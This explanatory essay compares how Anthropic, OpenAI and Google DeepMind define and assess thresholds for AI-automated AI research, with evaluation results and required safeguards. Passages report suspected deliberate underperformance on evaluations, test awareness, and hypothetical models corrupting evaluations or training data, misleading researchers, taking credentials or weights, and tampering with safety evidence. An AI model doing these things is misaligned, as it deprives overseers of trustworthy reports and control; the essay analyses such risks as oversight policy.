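- In Internal Research Debugging, the model gets the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to find out what went wrong.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same result.
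- In NanoGPT, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already trained language model at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it builds a machine learning model from competition data, and OpenAI ranks its predictions against reference solutions.

OpenAI uses the debugging and kernel tests as a first stage and the other three as a second. The tests resemble real work, and debugging failed experiments is close to what an engineer on a research team does. Thezvi considered GPT-6.2 Astra's NanoGPT result a huge jump over earlier models. But all five tests give the model a well-specified job. They don't measure how much faster OpenAI's researchers get things done, which is what the High threshold concerns.

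OpenAI's framework sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance. An internal committee then weighs the results together with other evidence, so the scores alone aren't decisive. Thezvi thought the five tests didn't give a great picture by themselves but were good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. That seems right, but it means the most relevant evidence is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

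OpenAI's decision to place Astra above the High threshold and Sol below it illustrates the difficulty. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost, and that many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model. Thezvi also found a very small gap between them on OpenAI's version of a general capabilities index, despite substantial differences on other tests. If High depends on a model's impact on researchers, a cheaper, widely used model could matter more than a better one. OpenAI seems instead to be rating what a model can do when it matters most, which is a sensible way to anticipate danger but not quite how the threshold is defined.

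The scores may also be too low. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and thezvi suspects that it deliberately underperformed on some biology evaluations. There is no direct evidence that it did so on the research tests. If it did, its High rating would stand, but the tests would be weaker evidence that it is below Critical. OpenAI's framework calls for a method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

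OpenAI's view of what can go wrong at High also seems to have changed. In 2025 it described High mainly as the point by which it should have made progress on security and safety research to prepare for Critical. The November card describes more immediate dangers, none of which requires a fivefold speed-up. A model could alter evaluation results, generate bad training data or mislead researchers about experiments, and this might look like ordinary work and pass review. It could also obtain credentials or model weights and run without permission.

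On the Critical threshold, OpenAI wrote in September that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The statement is relevant to fully automated research, but it doesn't show whether the lagging indicator has been met, because people and AI could meet it together. To show that, OpenAI would need to publish how long its latest model generation took and compare that with 2024.

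### The "automated research intern"

Also in September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern". This sounds below High, since an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer. That is consistent with the model OpenAI released that month, which was not rated High.

The job titles are only a rough guide because High is defined by total impact, not seniority. A company can run many copies of an AI intern at once, and ten tireless interns might help a researcher as much as one engineer, but the need for supervision limits how many the researcher can use. If each intern's work takes an hour a day to check, ten of them fill the researcher's day, whereas a good engineer can work for a week and produce something usable. Whether an automated intern amounts to High therefore depends as much on how often its work needs correcting as on how difficult the work is.

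OpenAI might also have reached High internally before November, since it describes GPT-6.2 Astra only as the first model at that level that it has deployed externally. The framework covers important agents used only inside the company, but OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments". Internal use is what matters for this threshold, so the public could learn late that a model has reached it.

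### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Google DeepMind also distinguishes between AI that speeds up research and AI that takes it over. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the "acceleration" level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the "automation" level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

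Google DeepMind's acceleration level resembles Anthropic's doubling threshold but is looser, since people can disagree about what "substantially" means. Its automation level is narrower than Anthropic's replacement test in that it covers the work of a team, not the whole research staff. It is also stricter about cost, since Anthropic would count models that cost up to five times as much as the people they replace. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither level, based partly on tests in which models and human experts attempt the same research engineering tasks. That finding is a year old and Google has released stronger models since, so it is weak evidence about whether the company's current models have reached either level.

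Amazon's framework, from February 2025, has a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. It has no lower threshold for AI that greatly speeds up this work while people are still involved. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, includes AI research under "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level work without supervision.

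Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from particular catastrophes and asked whether a model would uniquely enable them. Automated research fits that approach poorly because the harm comes from whatever the research produces, but the approach doesn't rule out including it. OpenAI based its criteria for tracking a danger partly on Meta's and still included self-improvement, on the grounds that a runaway acceleration might be irreversible. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control and had no separate threshold for AI research. A loss-of-control test that catches models that deceive their operators could still miss an obedient model that doubles the pace of progress.

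The table compares the three developers with the most detailed thresholds. Google DeepMind's entries are from 2025.

| Company and level | What counts | Baseline | Main evidence | Stated finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles with AI a plausible cause of a substantial part | For progress, the higher of the expected pace without much AI help and the fastest sustained pace before it | Capability trends, staff estimates and forecasts | Met, according to its announcement of 10 November 2026 |
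| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer | The same researchers in 2024 | Five research and engineering tests, plus overall judgement | GPT-6.2 Astra meets it and GPT-6.2 Sol does not (November 2026) |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the time for several months | Pace of progress in 2024 | No specific test for either indicator | No model announced at this level; "not happening today" for fully autonomous self-improvement (September 2026) |
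| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster | Historical pace | Research engineering tests | Gemini 3 Pro below it (November 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team improving AI | Cost of the human team | Research engineering tests | Gemini 3 Pro below it (November 2025) |

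## How has Anthropic judged its own models?

For a year, Anthropic found that each new model fell short of its threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence each time. By the time it announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, most of the tests behind these findings were no longer informative because the models scored too high.

### From Opus 4.5 to the August report

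The doubts go back at least to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the entry-level threshold then in force, but wrote in the model's system card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It also promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5, although its policy required one only for models over the threshold. That was a sensible way to handle doubt, because Anthropic would write the report whether or not a model had crossed the threshold.

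Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. For each test, Anthropic had chosen a score below which it could easily rule out that a model had reached the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores. The company still put it below the threshold, mainly because of staff impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to its tools. METR (2026) later criticised the survey.

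Anthropic then dropped the entry-level threshold and applied the higher one in its February Risk Report. In one passage, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was not "at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research, but that it might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks. The higher threshold made the question easier to answer, though the evidence about the model was largely the same as in the system card.

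Mythos Preview followed in April and was the first model that Anthropic evaluated under the rewritten policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card by hugobowne, records that Anthropic again concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than before. The finding relied more on judgement than earlier ones because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests.

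In June Anthropic (2026) released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one new model. The August Risk Report covers them and every other model the company had up to 15 July, including two unreleased ones, Model 1 and Model 2. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Model 1 as broadly similar to the Mythos models and Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would keep Model 2 in-house.

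Anthropic concluded in August that it had still not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal benchmarks could no longer keep up with the models. The February report had said that Risk Reports would have to become more comprehensive if Anthropic became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. But Anthropic did not state how much doubt would make it stop answering "not crossed".

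### Did the risk rating rise?

Anthropic also rates the likelihood of a catastrophe from automated research, and accounts disagree about how that rating changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, reports that it stayed at "low", though with noticeably less conviction. Webull also gives the August rating as "low".

The February rating, however, was "very low", both in the summary table and in the section's overall assessment, where Anthropic applied it to marginal and absolute risk alike. The confusion probably comes from looser wording elsewhere in the February report. Anthropic called the risk "low for the time being" when discussing the model's capabilities, and ended its summary by calling all four of its priority risks low. Compared with those passages, the August rating looks unchanged. The formal assessments are the better guide, and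 the rating rose one step between them.

Reporters may have missed the increase because another one attracted more attention. Axios and SiliconANGLE both reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low" after a series of cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic rates that category separately.

It is hard to say how much a one-step change in rating means. Thezvi points out that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them. Anthropic itself mixed up the two lowest labels in the Mythos 5 system card, which it corrected in June because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. The direction of the change still makes sense. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February because it judged that its models were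 not capable enough, so the rating should rise as the company becomes less sure of that.

### Timed engineering tasks

Much of Anthropic's early evidence comes from engineering tasks that a computer can score and Anthropic can compare with the time an expert would take. One suite contains six such tasks. In the best known, the model must speed up a kernel, a small program for an AI chip, without changing its result, as in OpenAI's KernelGen test. The others involve forecasting a time series, training a language model, writing a compiler, and using trial-and-error learning on a text problem and on a four-legged robot.

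The score in the kernel task is the speed-up, so cutting a program's running time from 100 milliseconds to one millisecond gives a score of 100. Anthropic converts the score into hours of expert effort, counting a fourfold speed-up as one hour, a 200-fold speed-up as eight and a 300-fold speed-up as 40.

Hugobowne's notes give these results for three models:

| Model | Best speed-up | Equivalent expert effort |
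|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 252-fold | Between 8 and 40 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | 190-fold | Just under 8 hours |
| Mythos Preview | 399-fold | More than 40 hours |

The conversion is steep near the top. Going from a 4-fold to a 200-fold speed-up adds seven hours, while going from 200-fold to 300-fold adds 32. If a straight line joined the last two points, Opus 4.5's result would be worth about 25 hours, roughly three times as much as Opus 4.6's, even though Opus 4.6 was the newer model and, according to Anthropic, better in almost all respects. The difference probably reflects luck or the way each model approached the task. Because the measure can fall by two thirds when the model improves, it is a poor way to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

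Mythos Preview then scored above the top of the task's scale. Above that point, the task can't separate a model that does 50 hours' worth of work from one that does 500. A better model may not score higher, because the chip's maximum speed limits how much can be optimised.

By February, Opus 4.6 had already saturated or nearly saturated most of the suite. On a second suite, which uses scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer had chosen that threshold by judgement, so a score 0.013 above it is weak evidence that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule that out. Opus 4.6 had more room to improve on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software engineering tasks,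 where it solved an average of about 21 of the 45 hardest problems.

Like the biology tests, these tasks were always more useful for ruling out a threshold than for showing that a model had reached it. A model that can't speed up a kernel is unlikely to run a research programme, but it could have that skill and still be unable to decide which kernel is worth speeding up, or notice that the whole project is a mistake. The staff in the February survey described weaknesses of this kind in Opus 4.6. They thought it had strong "raw power" but lacked taste, could not manage an ambiguous task for a week, and was poor at revising its plans when it learned something new.

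### A bend in the index

As the tasks saturated, Anthropic paid more attention to how fast its models were improving overall. It tracks this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

Anthropic plots each model's score against its date. The points lie close to a straight line if progress is steady, and the line bends upwards if progress speeds up. Dividing the new slope by the old one gives the acceleration.

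In February Anthropic saw no clear sign that progress was accelerating. Mythos Preview was then several months ahead of the trend, which could mean that progress had accelerated or that there had been a one-time jump.

A made-up example shows how easily a one-time gain can be mistaken for a lasting speed-up. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and gains 2.5 points each time, or 10 points a year. Its first four models score 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and then one very good idea lifts the fifth to 15 instead of 10. A line through the last three models now rises by 20 points a year, so the rate of progress seems to have doubled. If the next two models gain the usual 2.5 points each, the line through the latest three rises by 10 points a year again. The developer keeps the benefit of its idea but progresses no faster than before.

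Outsiders can't easily distinguish these cases because they don't see all the models. Thezvi concedes that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that there was a step up at Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. They also make the public record a weak check on Anthropic's claims about itself.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the bend. *Autonomy Threat Models*, by hugobowne, summarises the argument. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to people's research. On inspection, some early reports that the model had made a major contribution by itself turned out to be exaggerated. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic did not think this was enough to double the pace of progress.

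Under the earlier illustrative formula, a fourfold gain doubles the pace if labour and computing power have equal weight, but raises it by only about 50% if labour has a weight of 0.3. Anthropic's conclusion therefore holds only if labour's weight is below half or its staff overestimated their gains. Both are plausible, but readers can't verify either from the figures.

Researchers' accounts of where a breakthrough came from are also biased. People remember who had the idea, but they are less likely to remember that AI had fixed the broken experiments that month, which gave them time to have it. People who are excited about a new model may instead credit it with work they would have done anyway, as seems to have happened with some of the early reports about Mythos Preview.

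The index also has gaps. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the evidence of acceleration comes from scores on well-specified tests, whereas much of research is working out what to test. Thezvi reports that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month's progress, although it did much better than earlier models on a test of Anthropic's own research problems. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave it few general skills. If so, a model could become much more useful for AI research while its index score hardly changed.

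Anthropic regards its threshold as an early warning. In its August report, it describes the case that worries it most as an "effective scaleup" of between 1,000-fold and 10-billion-fold within a year. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the scaleup is ninefold. Scaleups multiply from year to year, so 1,000-fold is about three normal years of progress and 10-billion-fold is about ten and a half. The threshold is two normal years of progress within one year. The warning would therefore come well before the top of this range, but the bottom is only about one and a half times as fast as the threshold, which may not leave much time if the pace is rising quickly.

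### Could Claude replace the researchers?

In August Anthropic also reported results from CoBench, which bears on the replacement test more directly than the kernel task does.

CoBench tests whether a model can find the root causes of real problems that arose inside Anthropic and that the company has since solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. It estimates that a full substitute for its research staff would score 85%. In thezvi's account of the report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

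Model 2 closed about a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview and 85%. That is a lot for a model that was barely ahead on the general index. Model 2 still fell well short of 85%, which supports Anthropic's finding that the model could not replace the company's researchers.

The scores are harder to interpret than they look, partly because of how Anthropic chose the problems. Suppose it began with 100 problems and removed 40 that Mythos Preview solved reliably. A score of 54.8% on the other 60 would mean that Mythos Preview could solve about 73 of the original 100. If Model 2 could also solve the 40 easy ones, its total would be about 78. This hypothetical example shows that a score on only the hard problems can make a model seem much less useful than it would be in everyday work.

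Removing those problems also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because only problems it sometimes or always fails remain. A later model with different weaknesses would not have the same disadvantage, yet Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview. Either Mythos 5 was worse at this kind of diagnosis, or the test is noisy enough that a difference of a few points means little. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss than its 8-point lead over Mythos Preview.

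The 85% mark is a judgement too. Finding out why something failed is an important part of research, but researchers also have to decide what to try and when to give up. A model might diagnose 90% of past problems and still be poor at choosing projects. Anthropic had also already solved the problems, which makes scoring possible but leaves out those that nobody at the company has solved. These may hold up progress the most.

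Staff opinion was also changing. In February, none of the 16 employees surveyed thought a model could soon replace an entry-level colleague. By August, according to thezvi, substantial numbers of engineers said this might be possible within several months. Anthropic still considered senior researchers especially hard to replace. These views fit the CoBench results reasonably well, but people who build AI systems may be too optimistic about them, and the engineers were making a prediction about models they had not yet used.

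Anthropic also looked briefly at fields outside AI, which its threshold covers in principle. One interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. In biotechnology, interviewees thought that language models had little effect on the development cycle so far, because physical work was the bottleneck. These few interviews are weak evidence, but they support Anthropic's decision to concentrate on AI research first.

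### How much of the work Claude does

Usage data measure how much Anthropic relies on its models in practice, which tests can't do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before the research preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in February 2025. Later figures are above 90%.

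The share of code that Claude writes is a limited measure of the pace of research. When an engineer describes a function in a sentence and Claude writes it, the engineer saves some typing, but the important decision may have been to write that function at all. The measure will also soon saturate, since it can't go above 100%, and it will then no longer distinguish a model that only writes code from one that also decides what the code should do.

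Anthropic also tracks how many lines of code each engineer merges per day. This number stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked independently for longer. The timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase. But more lines of code do not necessarily mean more progress, particularly if a model writes 200 lines where a careful engineer would have written 50.

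The share of research that Claude "leads" is closer to what the threshold is about. It rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August, which is striking, but 26% is still far from replacement and would not by itself double the staff's output. Suppose people spent no time on that 26% of the work because Claude did all of it. The same staff could then do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much as before. Claude would have to do half of the work alone to double their output in this way. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, and people still supervise some of the work that it leads.

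Staff estimates of their own productivity combine all of these effects, but they are subjective. The estimates have risen quickly. The table shows them alongside the pace of progress they would imply if research labour had a weight of 0.3 and computing power stayed the same, as in one of the earlier illustrations. The last two estimates come from The Indian Express' account of METR's polls and interviews, according to which the gain had doubled since staff were using Mythos 5.

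| Model that staff were using | Reported productivity, compared with no AI | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Mythos Preview | About 4 times | 1.5 times |
| Mythos 5 | About 6 times | 1.7 times |
| Most capable internal model, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | 2.1 times |

The right-hand column is only an illustration, because the estimates come from different groups of staff who answered different questions, and nobody knows the correct weight. But it shows why Anthropic's finding that progress had not doubled would eventually stop being true if productivity kept doubling.

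### The margin disappears

By the autumn, Anthropic was publishing estimates of the acceleration itself. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Thezvi reports that the estimate of 1.7 came from a later card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and preceded METR's estimate of 1.9. METR's estimate came only about six weeks after the first, and the unreleased models account for part of the increase.

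"At least 1.5" is an awkward way to report how close a company is to a threshold of 2, because it is only a lower bound. It helps show that acceleration has begun, but the true figure could still be 2 or more. Showing that a developer has not crossed the threshold requires an upper bound.

Experts outside Anthropic had also expected less. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic was surprised too, though it had access to far better data.

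The cause of the acceleration had also become clearer. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI, while warning that this number was uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it would have brought the pace to about 1.7 on its own. That is less than double, but AI's share of the acceleration is clearly substantial, which is all the policy requires of the cause. On this evidence, the condition about causes is much easier to satisfy than the one about speed.

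This can be reconciled with Anthropic's view that AI had not produced the leap to Mythos Preview, because METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time. AI could have contributed little to the research behind a model that Anthropic finished in the spring and a great deal to the models it trained between July and October. But that assumes Anthropic was right about the spring, and the main evidence comes from the people who did the research.

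In an amended prospectus in early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the confidential version. On 9 November Anthropic still put Mythos 5.2 below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (system card, quoted in Zinner). The next day it announced that it had met the threshold.

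The earlier findings may have been right, since a speed-up of 1.5 in the summer could have become nearly 2 by the autumn. But as its tests saturated, Anthropic kept "not crossed" as its default answer and expressed its doubts in the accompanying text. It would have been more cautious to treat the threshold as met once the company could no longer rule it out with reasonable confidence, although a threshold that counts as crossed whenever the evidence is poor would cause false alarms. After Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write sabotage reports regardless. This was a good compromise, because the company applied one of the precautions early without claiming that the model had reached the threshold.

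### Speeding up, but not yet twice as fast

While Anthropic was concluding that its models had not crossed its threshold, its leaders were saying publicly that AI was already speeding up AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote early in 2026 that AI now wrote much of the company's code and was substantially speeding up progress on its next generation of systems. In the summer the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, reported that AI had started to speed up AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In November Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, responded to METR's assessment that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

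For most of the year, Anthropic's claims about how much AI speeds up its research are consistent. In August, Webull reported, the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Both claims can be true because a speed-up of 1.5 is large enough to fit 12 months of progress into eight, but is still less than 2.

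The statements from early 2026 are harder to reconcile. Amodei described a substantial acceleration at around the time of the February Risk Report, but Anthropic's best estimate in that report was that progress had been relatively steady for about a year. Both could be true if research was getting harder. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of its former pace, and that AI made it 25% faster. The overall pace would then have stayed the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Alternatively, Amodei may have been thinking of how quickly people got their work done, or progress may already have been accelerating without yet showing up in the index. Anthropic had low confidence in its estimate of the trend, so the February data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

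"Substantially" is also vague enough to fit almost any finding. An investor who reads that AI is substantially accelerating a company's progress may get a quite different impression from a regulator who reads that the company is below its threshold, even if both statements are accurate. Anthropic could have prevented this much earlier by publishing the estimated speed-up with its range, as it had begun to do in part by September.

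According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote on 30 November that today's AI can't yet build its successor without human involvement but may be able to in the near future. Anthropic had already announced that it had met the threshold, but the two statements don't conflict, because progress can double while people still direct the research. METR had likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training a model.

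## What must a developer do once a threshold is crossed?

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, its policy did not automatically require any delay. Under its 2025 policy, a similar finding would have called for security strong enough to protect the model's weights from state-backed thieves. OpenAI's rule for its top level sounds stricter, since the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But when one of its models reached that level in cybersecurity in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused only some of the work and released the model within a month of its first warning.

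### Fixed safeguards under the 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) paired each threshold with required safeguards. A model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher needed the "ASL-3 Security Standard", which was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the weights. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a package of safeguards.)

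Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This put the burden of proof on the developer, so a lack of known incidents would not have been enough. A good case might have shown that the model could not change training code without review, and that reviewers reliably caught flaws that colleagues had planted to test them.

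The upper threshold, for dramatic acceleration, required at least ASL-4 security, which had to withstand attacks by states. Anthropic had not yet decided what that involved, but it promised to describe the safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would also act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Version 3.4 reverses this default for the AI research threshold, which counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. The change is important because Anthropic's tests had mostly stopped being informative.

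### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. For automated AI research, Anthropic plans to:

- run "moonshot" research projects on defending its models against the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude;
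- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and test whether its auditing methods work;
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together;
- publish the findings in risk reports, with outside review.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer should be able to make a strong case that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing them. This case should also cover insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. By this stage AI may have done much of the research behind these arguments, so the developer has to consider whether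 a model might have tampered with the evidence.

Anthropic could do everything it planned without meeting the recommendations, because its plans are mostly activities and the recommendations call for results. It could finish a moonshot project and learn that it still can't keep out a determined state attacker. It could also log every action its models take without anyone noticing the one that mattered, which is a real concern because people read so few of the transcripts its monitors flag.

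Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known biological and chemical weapons and on sabotage. On AI research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, and that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on other developers. A "highly capable" model here is one that crosses the AI research threshold.

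| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
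| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. Dario Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed a year to make its models secure against states, it would delay for about three months and could then go ahead before finishing the security work.

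The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of good safeguards at every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If three rivals are close to the threshold, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting this evidence for each, its chance of getting it for all three is only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, assuming the three are independent).

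This leaves out the most worrying situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic was probably in this situation in November 2026. OpenAI released its first model rated High for self-improvement a week after Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else was close. Strong evidence that every competitor had contained the risk would have been just as hard to find, because AI agents had broken into other companies that summer.

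### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

The only specific safeguard OpenAI requires for a model rated High in self-improvement is security that meets its High standard. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. It would make more sense to require misalignment safeguards for self-improvement too, since OpenAI now associates that level with dangers such as models that corrupt evaluations and training data. The framework partly addresses this by calling for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is rated High or Critical in any category.

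At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said what these would be. The length of a halt therefore depends on how long OpenAI takes to specify them, which could be an afternoon if it had a draft ready or years if nobody knew how to control such a model. Specifying them would not be quite enough, though, because another part of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development.

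OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on rivals have opposite starting points. OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may relax them, under the conditions described earlier, once it has rigorously confirmed that a competitor has a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic starts with its own plans and must do more only once it has good evidence about its competitors. The difference matters most when neither company knows much about its rivals, as is usually the case, because OpenAI must then keep its full safeguards while Anthropic can decide for itself whether to do more than it planned.

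In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommends level 3 on RAND's security scale for its acceleration threshold and level 4 for its automation threshold. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and level 4 to stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies. Anthropic's industry recommendations also call for roughly level 4 at Anthropic's own threshold.

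Google DeepMind also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, before releasing a model that has reached a threshold. It extended this practice to large-scale internal use for its AI research thresholds, which is sensible because a model can do a lot of research before its release.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

According to Anthropic, its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to stop if it couldn't. The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment because of what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence what happens next. Anthropic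 added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic could instead have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and openly changed the rules before it reached those levels. That was more honest, but it also meant that Anthropic removed the commitment less than nine months before it announced that it had met its threshold.

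Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it publicly in February, although in a 2024 primer he had endorsed a rule much like the one Anthropic dropped. Williams and Freund of GovAI gave the new version a mixed review.

Some of the best evidence against the change comes from Anthropic's own review of the old policy. The company credits its ASL-3 requirements with pushing it to develop better filters for blocking dangerous content, and says the requirements as a whole proved feasible at a reasonable cost. The binding rule therefore worked the one time it was seriously tested. Anthropic now relies on a public roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" safety goals and promises to grade itself on them. Missing one of these goals would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't delay a launch as missing a requirement would have, so managers have a much weaker reason to find the staff and money.

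The reply is that ASL-3 was easier to achieve than security against states, because it protects against attackers with limited resources and a single company can afford it. Security against states may need help from governments, so a company that promises it may be unable to keep that promise. This is a good reason not to promise such security by a certain date, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to wait, since a company can always wait by itself.

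Others doubt that faster AI research should lead to a pause at all. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, argues that developers have long used AI to improve AI, and that the real danger is letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight. On this view, a developer that crosses the threshold should have to prove that people are still in charge, and could continue if it did. That addresses one of the main worries about automated research, but it does little about theft or a sudden shift of power to the leading company, both of which could happen with people firmly in charge.

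### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

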